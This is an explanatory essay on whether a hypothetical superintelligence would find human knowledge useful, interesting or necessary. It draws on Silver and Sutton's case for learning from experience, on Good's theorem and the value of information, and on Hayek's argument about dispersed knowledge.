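# Whether a superintelligent system would find human knowledge worth learning from

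## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Philosophers, computer scientists and technology executives disagree about whether such a system would have any reason or wish to learn from human knowledge. Human knowledge here means whatever people have recorded or can tell, including theories, proofs, observations, skills, histories, art and facts about themselves. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence comes from weaker systems, theory, or analogy with people and animals.

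The question is already a practical one, because some authors, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, now write partly for AI systems. People who do so may hope to teach the systems facts or persuade them of opinions. In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this can work for long. He thinks that his summaries of evidence help today's systems, but that within a few years the systems will write equally good ones, and that a superintelligence that thought a matter through for itself would go far beyond anything his essay could add. He leaves open which theory of AI motivation would give a good essay any lasting influence.

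### What counts as superintelligence

In his 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which the system must be more capable than large organisations of people. The report adds that even this system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or repair the climate. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates a similar limit with tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence could not beat a person who played without mistakes. These limits matter here because an all-knowing system would have nothing to learn from anyone.

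Some executives now use "superintelligence" loosely, as another name for AI in general, a habit that Tom's Guide criticised in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a system. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, whereas most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, from the same month, describes superintelligence as still hypothetical, with no agreed technical threshold, and notes that present systems make basic errors in long projects. This report uses the word in its strict sense, which no existing system meets.

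### Three questions in one

"Worth learning from" combines three questions: whether human knowledge would help the system reach its goals (usefulness), whether it would interest the system for its own sake (interest), and whether the system needs it to become capable at all (need).

Knowledge can be useful, interesting or needed without being all three. The psychology paper *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* gives the example of someone checking Twitter, who may learn of an accident on the road to work and take another route, or may read about a celebrity's love life and do nothing differently. The traffic report is useful, while the gossip is only interesting. Most adults once needed a primer to learn to read, but few would find one useful or interesting today. A superintelligence might likewise owe its abilities to human text and have no further use for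 it, or it might find people fascinating but gain nothing from them.

Usefulness depends on goals. A terminal, or final, goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would still want computers to calculate more decimals, and many kinds of information, since better information tends to produce better decisions. "Want" here describes what an agent's choices aim at and implies no feeling.

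Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better an agent expects to do if it learns the information before deciding. Suppose an agent must put a weather station at one of two sites. Site A, beside a volcano, is worth 10 if the volcano is extinct and nothing if it is active, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Site B is worth 6 either way. Without more information, A is worth 5 on average, so the agent picks B and gets 6. Now suppose it first reads a record of past eruptions that shows whether the volcano is extinct. Half the time it will learn that the volcano is extinct and pick A for 10, and half the time it will learn that the volcano is active and pick B for 6, which averages 8. The value of the information is the difference between 8 and 6, which is 2.

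If B were worth 11, the same record would be worth nothing, because nothing in it could change the agent's choice. And if reading the record took time or storage worth more than 2 to the agent, it would do better not to read it. In the idealised model the value of information is never negative, but Bostrom points out that the model omits some complications, such as agents who value knowledge for its own sake.

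The question is partly about interest. *Curiosity Is Contagious* notes that psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity and defines it broadly as a drive state for information. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom with hunger and curiosity with appetite, because boredom pushes an animal away from surroundings that offer little information and curiosity pulls it toward a particular source. The two feel nearly opposite, since a bored person's attention drifts and time drags, while a curious person is absorbed and enjoys it. Yet both lead to much the same behaviour, a search for something new to learn.

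Because the behaviour and the feeling are separable, it makes sense to define both words by function when the subject is a machine. Curiosity is then a drive that makes learning rewarding in itself, and boredom a drive that makes repetition, or the absence of learning, unrewarding in itself, whether or not the system feels anything. A programmer can install a simple version of curiosity by rewarding a system whenever it meets something it predicted badly. "Drive" is still an imprecise word. Bostrom objects that it suggests an inner tug, and notes that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file tax returns, although filing them serves most people's goals. In the volcano example, an agent without curiosity opens the record only if it might affect some present or future decision, whereas a curious agent may read it anyway.

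### How present systems learn

Whether a system *needs* human knowledge is partly a question about training, and two methods in use today start from very different places.

A language model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that do not yet encode anything useful. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it enormous quantities of text, most of which people wrote. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that did. To predict well across recipes, court judgments and physics papers, the network has to learn a good deal of what the writers knew. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given half a recipe, it will write the rest, but it does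 not reliably answer questions.

Developers then train the base model further. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes the usual method as tuning on examples from human experts and on human preferences between answers. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and those that earn a reward become more likely. The reward may come from a person who judges the answer before anyone has acted on it. It may also come from a test in the world or on a computer, such as whether a program the model wrote runs. Such tests leave more room for answers that no human judge would have thought of or approved.

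Self-play trains a system without human text. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and similar games, started with the rules and a network with random settings, and no human games. It played against itself, at first almost aimlessly, and training moved the network toward the choices that worked. Its opponent improved as it did, so it could keep learning from the games. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies and changed how people play. They also acknowledge that such systems did well on closed problems with one exactly defined reward but did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Unlike a chess game, a negotiation or a medical treatment often has no undisputed result.

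Many systems fall between these methods. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may overcome a shortage of good human text by generating their own data, in simulation or in the world. But learning from experience can still involve people. Silver and Sutton give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including time spent with humans.

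### Three kinds of human knowledge

The answers to the three questions depend on the sort of knowledge involved. This report uses its own division of knowledge into truths that a thinker could work out, facts that someone must observe, and facts about people. Facts about people are strictly a special case of observed facts, but they have their own category because people can often report things about themselves that no outsider could see, and because several of the later arguments concern people specifically.

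A proof is the clearest example of something a thinker could work out. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which in turn bears on how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics step by step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The proof required no measurements, and others can check it without relying on Alpöge's word. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*,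 that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer checked proofs far more strictly than he did.

A superintelligence that used facts about primes would have a use for this theorem, although if it could prove the theorem again unaided, reading the proof would only save it work. Whether the proof would interest it depends on whether it has a drive that rewards mathematics, and perhaps on whether the proof could still surprise it. Whether it would need human work to reach the theorem is harder to judge. In the letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, which had settled a related problem over function fields. So although pure thought could in principle reach the theorem, the actual proof built on earlier human work.

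The date of an eruption can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone. To know that Vesuvius buried Pompeii in AD 79, someone had to see the eruption and write it down, or someone has to date the ash. A superintelligence with good instruments could date the ash without reading any Roman texts, but some of what Pliny the Younger saw from across the bay survives only in his letters. The date is useful to a system that forecasts eruptions, but a curious system would gain little from it unless it fit or contradicted some larger pattern. No system needs this particular date to become capable, though it might need a great many such observations from some source.

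Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes that this sort of practical knowledge is now the bottleneck. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he wrote in November 2026 that to far surpass people in every field, models now need know-how in each field, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than more intelligence. Wang's company builds such models, and he did not say how much of the missing know-how people have already written down.

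One kind of fact about people is what a poem meant to its readers. Tennyson's *In Memoriam* comforted Queen Victoria after Prince Albert died, and a perfect analysis of its metre would not reveal that. Silver and Sutton mention everyday cases, such as whether someone liked a cake or how badly a head aches, where the person's own report is the natural evidence. A system that aims to console, persuade or trade with people could clearly use such facts. Bostrom's calculator of pi would have little use for them unless people could help or obstruct it. One of the main points in dispute is whether a curious system would take an interest in Victoria's grief, or anyone's. Not every system needs such facts to become capable, since AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without them. A language model absorbs many of them in pretraining, whether or not its other abilities depend on them.

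Many human works mix the three. A medical textbook may contain statistical theorems, the results of drug trials and patients' descriptions of pain, and a system might have reason to skip one chapter and read the next.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

One view is that a superintelligence would outgrow human knowledge, because data from its own experience would dwarf what people have supplied, as Silver and Sutton expect. Another is that it would still find human knowledge useful, because pursuing goals in the real world requires observations and facts about people that it could not get by thinking alone. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have each put forward a third view, that a curious superintelligence would find humanity interesting. A fourth is that it would not need to feel curiosity or boredom, because it could calculate the value of information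 instead, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*.

The four views answer different questions, so some of them are compatible. Someone could hold that human records would stay useful for centuries and that the system reading them would take no interest in them. A system could also outgrow human knowledge that it needed at first. Where the views conflict, it is often over matters of fact. One is how much human knowledge a system could work out without reading it, and what resources that would take. Those who expect it to outgrow people must assume that it could work out most of this knowledge or make the missing observations itself. Another is whether training on human data limits what a system can learn, and what such data adds to a system that already teaches itself. The answers bear on whether human knowledge is a foundation, an aid or an obstacle. The dispute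 over whether a system would take an interest in human knowledge depends partly on whether existing systems show anything like curiosity, boredom or a taste for human content, and partly on whether such traits would survive in a far more capable system.

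## The view that a superintelligence would outgrow human knowledge

Silver and Sutton's paper is the main recent statement of this view. Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then on AlphaZero. They expect AI systems to learn more and more from the results of their own actions. Their subject is how to build a superhuman system, so their argument is mostly about whether that requires human knowledge, and less directly about whether a superintelligence, once it existed, could still learn from that knowledge.

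### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton grant that training on human text reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but they doubt that imitation alone can go much further. They think that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. For example, a system that can already solve every exercise in an algebra textbook will gain little from a thousand more textbooks like it.

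Some of the most valuable knowledge is missing from human data because nobody has discovered it yet. Silver and Sutton mention new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs. The point is weaker for theorems, since an unstated theorem may still follow from axioms and techniques that people have written down. AlphaProof, for example, started from proofs written by mathematicians and then solved problems that were new to it. Reasoning from existing texts is much less likely to reveal all the side effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

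Silver and Sutton also think that human judges limit what AI systems can achieve. Suppose a model proposes two experiments, and a panel of chemists prefers the more conventional one. Training on the panel's preferences makes the model less likely to propose the other, even if it would have worked. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance and recommend "grounded" rewards, which depend on the results of a system's actions. The reward could be based on the tensile strength of a simulated sample for a system that designs materials, or on carbon dioxide measurements for one meant to slow global warming.

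I think calling the ceiling "impenetrable" is too strong, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. Someone who has failed for days to open a puzzle box can see at once that a friend has opened it. But the ceiling is a problem when judges can't tell how good an idea is until somebody tries it.

A system that learns from human knowledge can also learn human errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, and might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits. An agent that learned from the thought of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and later ones to Newtonian mechanics and then to quantum mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton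 argue that an agent that never did this would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The view that a superintelligence would outgrow human knowledge is more persuasive about theories than about observations. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses partly because they took them for omens, and modern astronomers still use the records to work out how the Earth's rotation has slowed. A system that learned from Babylonian texts would get a bad theory of eclipses, but also observations that nobody can now repeat.

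Silver and Sutton propose training a system on data that improves as the system does. Self-play provides such data, whereas a strong system soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating practice problems. They want agents that learn in one continuous stream over months or years, and that act through computers, telescopes and robotic arms instead of only talking to people. They also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect systems to find better ones. A superintelligence of this kind might have to translate human texts into its own terms before it could use them, though this would probably take little effort.

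Silver and Sutton concede a good deal to human knowledge. A user who wanted to get fitter could supply the goal and some feedback, and a neural network would turn measurements of heart rate, sleep and exercise into a reward. They suggest that a little human data might support a lot of autonomous learning this way. As their example of the dog shows, they also count dealings with people as experience. By that standard, a system that interviewed eyewitnesses to an eruption would be learning from experience as well as from people.

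### From the bitter lesson to the start-ups

The view grew partly out of an observation about AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin because the cost of computation fell exponentially. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a program may get better results for a few years, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available, and general methods such as search and learning make better use of it.

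Language models only partly fit this lesson. Programmers did not write their knowledge in by hand, and the models learn by a general method that improves with computation, but they learn from human text. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example. He said they allowed an enormous increase in scale, but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than what people have stored on it. One can accept everything in the 2019 essay without thinking that human text is a dead end, because that conclusion also requires believing that the text will run short of useful things to learn.

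Silver left DeepMind around the beginning of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he told WIRED that human data were like a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves were like a renewable source that never runs out. The comparison works well for general abilities, since a system may be able to practise reasoning with material from people or through its own experiments. It doesn't work for particular facts, because a system could not learn what Pliny saw from across the bay by doing a century of chemistry experiments.

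Investors have taken the idea seriously. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* described negotiations for about one billion dollars, which would have been the largest first round for a European start-up. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that Silver's company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September the company had a valuation of $5 billion and six additional "cofounders", according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. This money is evidence of confidence in Silver and his methods, but of little else. Investors have also put very large sums into language models, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect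 much from such models.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a second company, Oak Lab, in Toronto in July 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company wants its systems to learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this was impossible with current technology but might be feasible in five to ten years.

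Oak Lab's approach gives another reason to expect a superintelligence to leave human ideas behind. In *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS), Sutton outlined a design for a superintelligent agent that creates its own concepts. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns how to do the task, learns to predict what will follow, and uses the prediction in planning. For instance, a robot might notice door handles, practise reaching them, and later plan a route through a building without considering each motor movement.

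Sutton argues that nobody can say in advance which concepts an agent should have, because that depends on the world it lives in. Javed draws a comparison with elite athletes, who often have private names for things they do, or no names at all. Human concepts suit human bodies and lives, and many of them might not suit a system with different senses and different work. I expect this to matter more for motor skills than for prime numbers.

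Javed and Sutton also reject one popular way around the shortage of human text, which is to generate artificial data. Javed asks who would decide which artificial data were worth generating if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on holiday. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He says engineers could simulate fifty universes without helping the drone much unless somebody first worked out what it needed to learn. The interviewers, Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, had a good counterexample in self-driving cars. Huang understood that many of the newest companies in that field train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulators and correct them whenever they fail to match the road. He doesn't object to simulators that an agent builds and corrects for itself.

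Sutton and colleagues have already published results from part of this programme in *Nature*, where they described a training method called continual backprop. An ordinary network starts with random settings, and Sutton says that training gradually reduces their variety, which leaves the network less able to learn new things. Continual backprop keeps adding new random units. The method would be useful whether the network was learning from people or from any other source.

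### Does the learning ever end?

Oak Lab's founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent must therefore rely on approximations, and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A driver who moves from Arizona to Norway has to learn about ice, and may forget some of what she knew about dust storms.

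MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) pointed out that an agent which is part of its environment can't model that environment in every detail. It would have to include a complete model of itself, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. Intelligence doesn't remove this limit, so it would also apply to a superintelligence.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It treats an agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is the agent's world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. In principle, the grid can run any program, including an agent. The world always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is.

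Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity and define using algorithmic complexity. The complexity of one string given another is the length of the shortest program that outputs the first when it receives the second as input. An agent scores well on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex taken alone but predictable given its past. Pressing one key forever scores badly because the behaviour is too simple, and pressing keys at random scores badly because past presses don't help predict later ones. To keep scoring well, the agent has to keep finding new things that it can learn. The researchers show that in this setting an agent that stops learning does worse than it could have done. When they tried it with artificial neural networks, deep nonlinear networks (the usual kind) had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear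 ones did better as they grew.

The result depends on a goal that rewards continual learning, so it doesn't show that every superintelligence would keep learning. A superintelligence that wanted only to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe could stop almost immediately. Sutton's informal argument applies more broadly, to any agent whose goals depend on a large and changing part of the world. Most goals that people worry about or hope for are of that kind.

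It is less clear whether such an agent would keep learning from *people*. People are part of the big world. Sutton told the Sequoia partners that he cared what they were thinking because he was talking to them about investment, and that he could not learn their thoughts from artificial data. A superintelligence that traded or negotiated with people would have a similar reason to find out what they thought, but it might need to ask them much less often than Sutton would. Javed argues that the two largest systems in the world could never fully model each other because they would be equally complex. That argument would not apply to people and a system much more complex than they are.

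The big world hypothesis also implies that there is always something else to learn. An agent with limited capacity has to choose what to learn, and it could study the chemistry of distant planets or the behaviour of other AI systems instead of human history. So the hypothesis gives a good reason to think that a superintelligence would never know everything people could tell it, but no reason to think that learning it would be a high priority.

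### Human text as a starting point

Many of Sutton's critics agree that systems should learn from experience but disagree with him about where they should start. After Sutton set out his doubts about language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a system a starting point comparable to the one evolution gave animals. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth, too soon to have learned how from scratch, because natural selection shaped its body and brain over millions of years. Nobody can repeat that process for a machine, but developers can give a network a great deal of knowledge by training it to predict text.

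Learning from nothing is hard outside games because random attempts rarely earn a reward. A network with random settings that tried to write a useful computer program would in effect type at random. It would almost never produce a program that ran, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. A network that has read a million programs will often get close enough to earn a reward. Silver and Sutton themselves note that human data reduced the need for exploration, although they regret that researchers then neglected exploration.

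The comparison between a system that learns from human text and a foal that inherits its abilities is imperfect. Evolution kept what worked, but libraries also preserve people's mistaken beliefs, so a system that starts from text has more to unlearn than a foal does. An adult animal depends on its genes without ever having to study them, so even a perfect comparison would only show that a system needs human knowledge at the beginning.

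Huang and Lin put a similar objection to Oak Lab's founders. When Sutton said that animals do not learn by copying correct answers, Huang replied that she had learned that way in school. Sutton answered that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, and that squirrels don't go to school. Huang pointed out that squirrels can't prove theorems. Lin added that human knowledge has grown over the past 10,000 years while the brain has changed little, and that a child can learn that knowledge much faster at school than by rediscovering it.

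The founders conceded more on this point than their reputation would suggest. Javed told Lin he was "totally right", and said that their systems should encounter human culture as part of their experience and learn from it. He said that even a scientist who overturns a field first accumulates existing knowledge and then builds new concepts from experience. He objects to models no longer learning once people start using them, but not to pretraining. Sutton said that learning from others was extremely important, and that there was no reason in principle why existing knowledge and new learning should conflict. AlphaZero's success without human games made him feel vindicated, but he said it "could have gone either way", since prior knowledge can help.

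Sutton expects people to matter less as teachers. Future robots will be digital, so their makers will be able to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new one on the internet. Much of what the original robot learned from human text might survive in the copies, even if they never trained on that text themselves.

### Insufficient or dispensable

The claim that human data are insufficient is often confused with the claim that they are dispensable, but a system could need more than human data and still need human data. The case that they are insufficient is fairly strong, at least for systems that only imitate. *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, in The Decoder, reported that in June 2026 Sutton went further and argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. AlphaProof's success at the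 mathematical olympiad does not show what a language model can discover when it has to judge its own work, because AlphaProof learned by trial and error with a formal proving system that could check its proofs. Sutton treats mathematics and games as special cases because their rules specify exactly what each step will lead to. His doubts are more plausible for medicine or politics, where no program can certify that an answer is right.

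The claim that human data are dispensable needs much stronger evidence. AlphaZero supports it for board games. Silver and Sutton also mention an argument that pursuing a single reward well enough in a complex environment "may" be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills. They allow that environment to include people. Silver's stated aim for Ineffable Intelligence is bolder: a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted by The Decoder. If he succeeded without using human data, he would show that a system can become superhuman without human teachers.

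He would not have shown that the system had nothing left to learn from them. The prediction that experience will dwarf human data is about quantity, and a small record can be worth more than a huge one if it contains the fact a decision depends on. In the earlier volcano example, a single page on past eruptions changed the agent's choice.

Silver and Sutton observe that a system which learns from the physical world has to wait for the world to respond, and that even a drug designed with AI needs lengthy trials. They suggest that these delays might slow AI's ability to improve itself. The delays also give a system a reason to read existing research, because if it has the results of a ten-year trial, it doesn't have to spend ten years repeating it.

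## The view that human knowledge would stay useful

The ten-year trial is one case of a general argument. Almost any agent can pursue its goals better if it knows more about the world, and people have recorded many things that would be hard to rediscover. The argument applies even if the agent is not curious and does not care about people, as long as the records could change what it does. Decision theory gives a way to check when they could.

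### What a record is worth

The eruption record in the volcano example was always right. Most human records are less reliable, and the general formula for the value of information, V, allows for that:

$$V = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h\mid e)\,u(a,h)\;-\;\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h)\,u(a,h)$$

*h* is a way the world might be, *a* is an action, *u(a,h)* is how good that action would be in *h*, and *e* is something the agent might read. The part after the minus sign is the value the agent expects if it chooses now. To find it, the agent averages *u(a,h)* for each action over every *h*, weighted by probability, and takes the highest average. The part before the minus sign repeats this for each *e*, using the probabilities the agent would hold after reading it, and then averages the results.

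Suppose an agent must choose between two plans, one of which will pay 100 and the other nothing. Plan A has a 0.6 chance of being the one that pays, so without more information the agent picks A and expects 60. If it then finds a human record that identifies the paying plan correctly 80% of the time, it does best to follow the record, which raises its expected payoff to 80, so the record is worth 20. Following the record can still do harm. In 12% of cases A pays and the record wrongly points to B, but in 32% of cases B pays and the record correctly points to B, so the agent gains 100 in a net 20% of cases.

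Next, suppose the agent has a test of its own that is right 95% of the time, and that the test and the record make their errors independently. With the test alone it expects 95. If it also reads the record, there are four possibilities:

| Test points to | Record points to | How often | Chance that A pays | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 46% | 99% | A |
| A | B | 13% | 88% | A |
| B | A | 10% | 24% | B |
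| B | B | 31% | 2% | B |

The better plan is always the one the test points to, so the record has no value to the agent, although it does change what the agent believes. When the test points to B, the chance that B works is about 93%. A record that points to A lowers it to 76%, but B is still the better choice. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) describes the same effect in communication between language models, where a question can reveal a lot about the listener and still have no value if the best message stays the same.

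The record would regain some value if it were right more than about 93% of the time. It would also be worth 20 again if the test cost 35 or more, because an agent without the record would then do no better by testing than by picking A. Two such records with independent errors would each be worth nothing alone but 0.4 together, because the agent should switch to A when both contradict a test that points to B. A superintelligence that judged human books one at a time could therefore undervalue the library, at least where the authors had not copied from one another.

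The test let the agent find out more for itself but did not make it better at reasoning. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which uses the same definition of value, points out that no agent limited to the same signals can expect to beat an ideal reasoner who has them. An agent that has only the record therefore can't expect more than 80, however intelligent it is. Intelligence can help indirectly, by getting more out of evidence the agent already has or by inventing the test. But if a superintelligence had no such test, the record would be worth as much to it as to a person with the same goals and beliefs.

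### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One estimate of a horse's chances might be based only on its jockey, and another on the jockey and much else. If each is correct relative to its own evidence, why should anyone prefer to bet on the second? Good answered that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a similar argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left an unpublished proof.

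The theorem holds because an agent that reads a record keeps every option it had before. It can ignore what it reads, which in the example means choosing A regardless and still expecting 60. It has reason to use the record in another way only if doing so is better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country. The states correspond to the things an agent might learn, and the regimes to its possible actions. The gain is zero only if a single action is best whatever the agent learns.

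Good also counted looking at a record as an observation, so his proof covers evidence that an agent already possesses but hasn't consulted, as long as consulting it takes negligible effort. A superintelligence with a digital archive of human writing would be in roughly this position. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a smudged date that is probably 1783 but might be 1788, so the archive doesn't have to be reliable or even fully legible.

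The proof of Good's theorem doesn't depend on what the agent wants, which is why theorists often list information among the instrumental goals that agents with very different terminal goals would share. But Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no shared instrumental goal can rank all of an agent's options, so predicting what the agent will do often requires knowing its terminal goals too. Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent wouldn't object to a free copy of the world's parish registers, but not that it would give up anything to get them.

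### Where the theorem stops

Ahmed and Salow stress that evidence is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. They mention the writer who would never finish a paper if she first read everything on its subject. A superintelligence would probably need very little computing to read, but it could need much more to think about what it had read. The agent in Good's proof sees at once everything that follows from what it has read. A real system might store the parish registers with almost no effort and then need a great deal of computing to work out what they implied about inherited disease. It would have to compare the value of doing so with the value of other uses for the computers. This limit would matter most often, because it applies to every record.

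The theorem also assumes that looking does not change the facts that success depends on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down in strategic settings where this assumption fails. Robbers who know that a bank clerk doesn't have the combination to the safe have no reason to threaten her, so she would be worse off if her manager taught it to her. A superintelligence that faced rivals of similar ability might likewise prefer to be visibly ignorant of some things. People who knew it was reading might also write to mislead it. If it discounted their claims correctly, it would lose little by reading them, but it would have to do more work to find the honest ones.

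Finally, Good's agent revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and existing systems do not. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains language models to look things up, says that these models are not perfect Bayesian updaters, so their actual gain from a search can differ from the gain an ideal agent would expect. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but it might still be unable to put an exact probability on everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents that follow the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that specifies only that a chance lies between 40% and 70%.

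Even an agent with exact probabilities can do worse by gathering evidence if it can't tell exactly what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, which a viewer can judge only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she now thinks an even number is more likely and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even. She loses the bet because 53 is odd. The same happens at every odd position, and even positions mislead her in the opposite way, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on disputed claims about what evidence is, and on somebody offering exactly the wrong bets. It also applies less to reading than to looking, since a computer can tell exactly which words a file contains even if it doubts that they are true.

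### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

None of this shows that people would know anything a superintelligence did not, but the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning gives a reason to think they would. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route) and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. He thought almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has.

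Hayek's objection to central planning was that no single mind ever has all the relevant facts. If one did, he wrote, the economic problem would be purely one of logic, and it was "just conceptually possible" that such a mind could find the solution that markets reach. Greater intelligence alone would not supply the missing facts, but better sensors and records might supply some of them.

Satellites and computers would do most to weaken Hayek's claim that knowledge of local circumstances, such as which ships have empty holds, can't be put into statistics. A planner in 1945 had to work from totals, which lump together goods that differ in quality and location. A superintelligence could keep a separate entry for every ship, and satellites and port computers could supply each ship's location. Live data would also help it keep up with the constant changes in circumstances that Hayek described.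 An old archive would not, because knowing that a hold is empty tonight is no use to a shipper next month. For knowledge like this, the system would need continual contact with the world, though not necessarily with people.

Some local knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. Hayek's essay doesn't use the term, though he mentions the value of knowing about someone's underused skill. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens his case by writing down previously tacit local knowledge and by letting people at the centre process much more local knowledge. For example, a camera and a force sensor might record a welder's hand movements better than she could describe them.

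Hayek says that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, and sensors weaken this part of his argument least. A superintelligence could infer many preferences from what people buy and do. But a couple may not know that they would give up a garden for a shorter commute until an estate agent shows them a particular flat, and before then they have no settled preference for a sensor to detect.

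Market prices already convey some of this knowledge in condensed form. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A superintelligence could likewise use prices to benefit from what millions of people know without asking any of them, as long as they kept trading.

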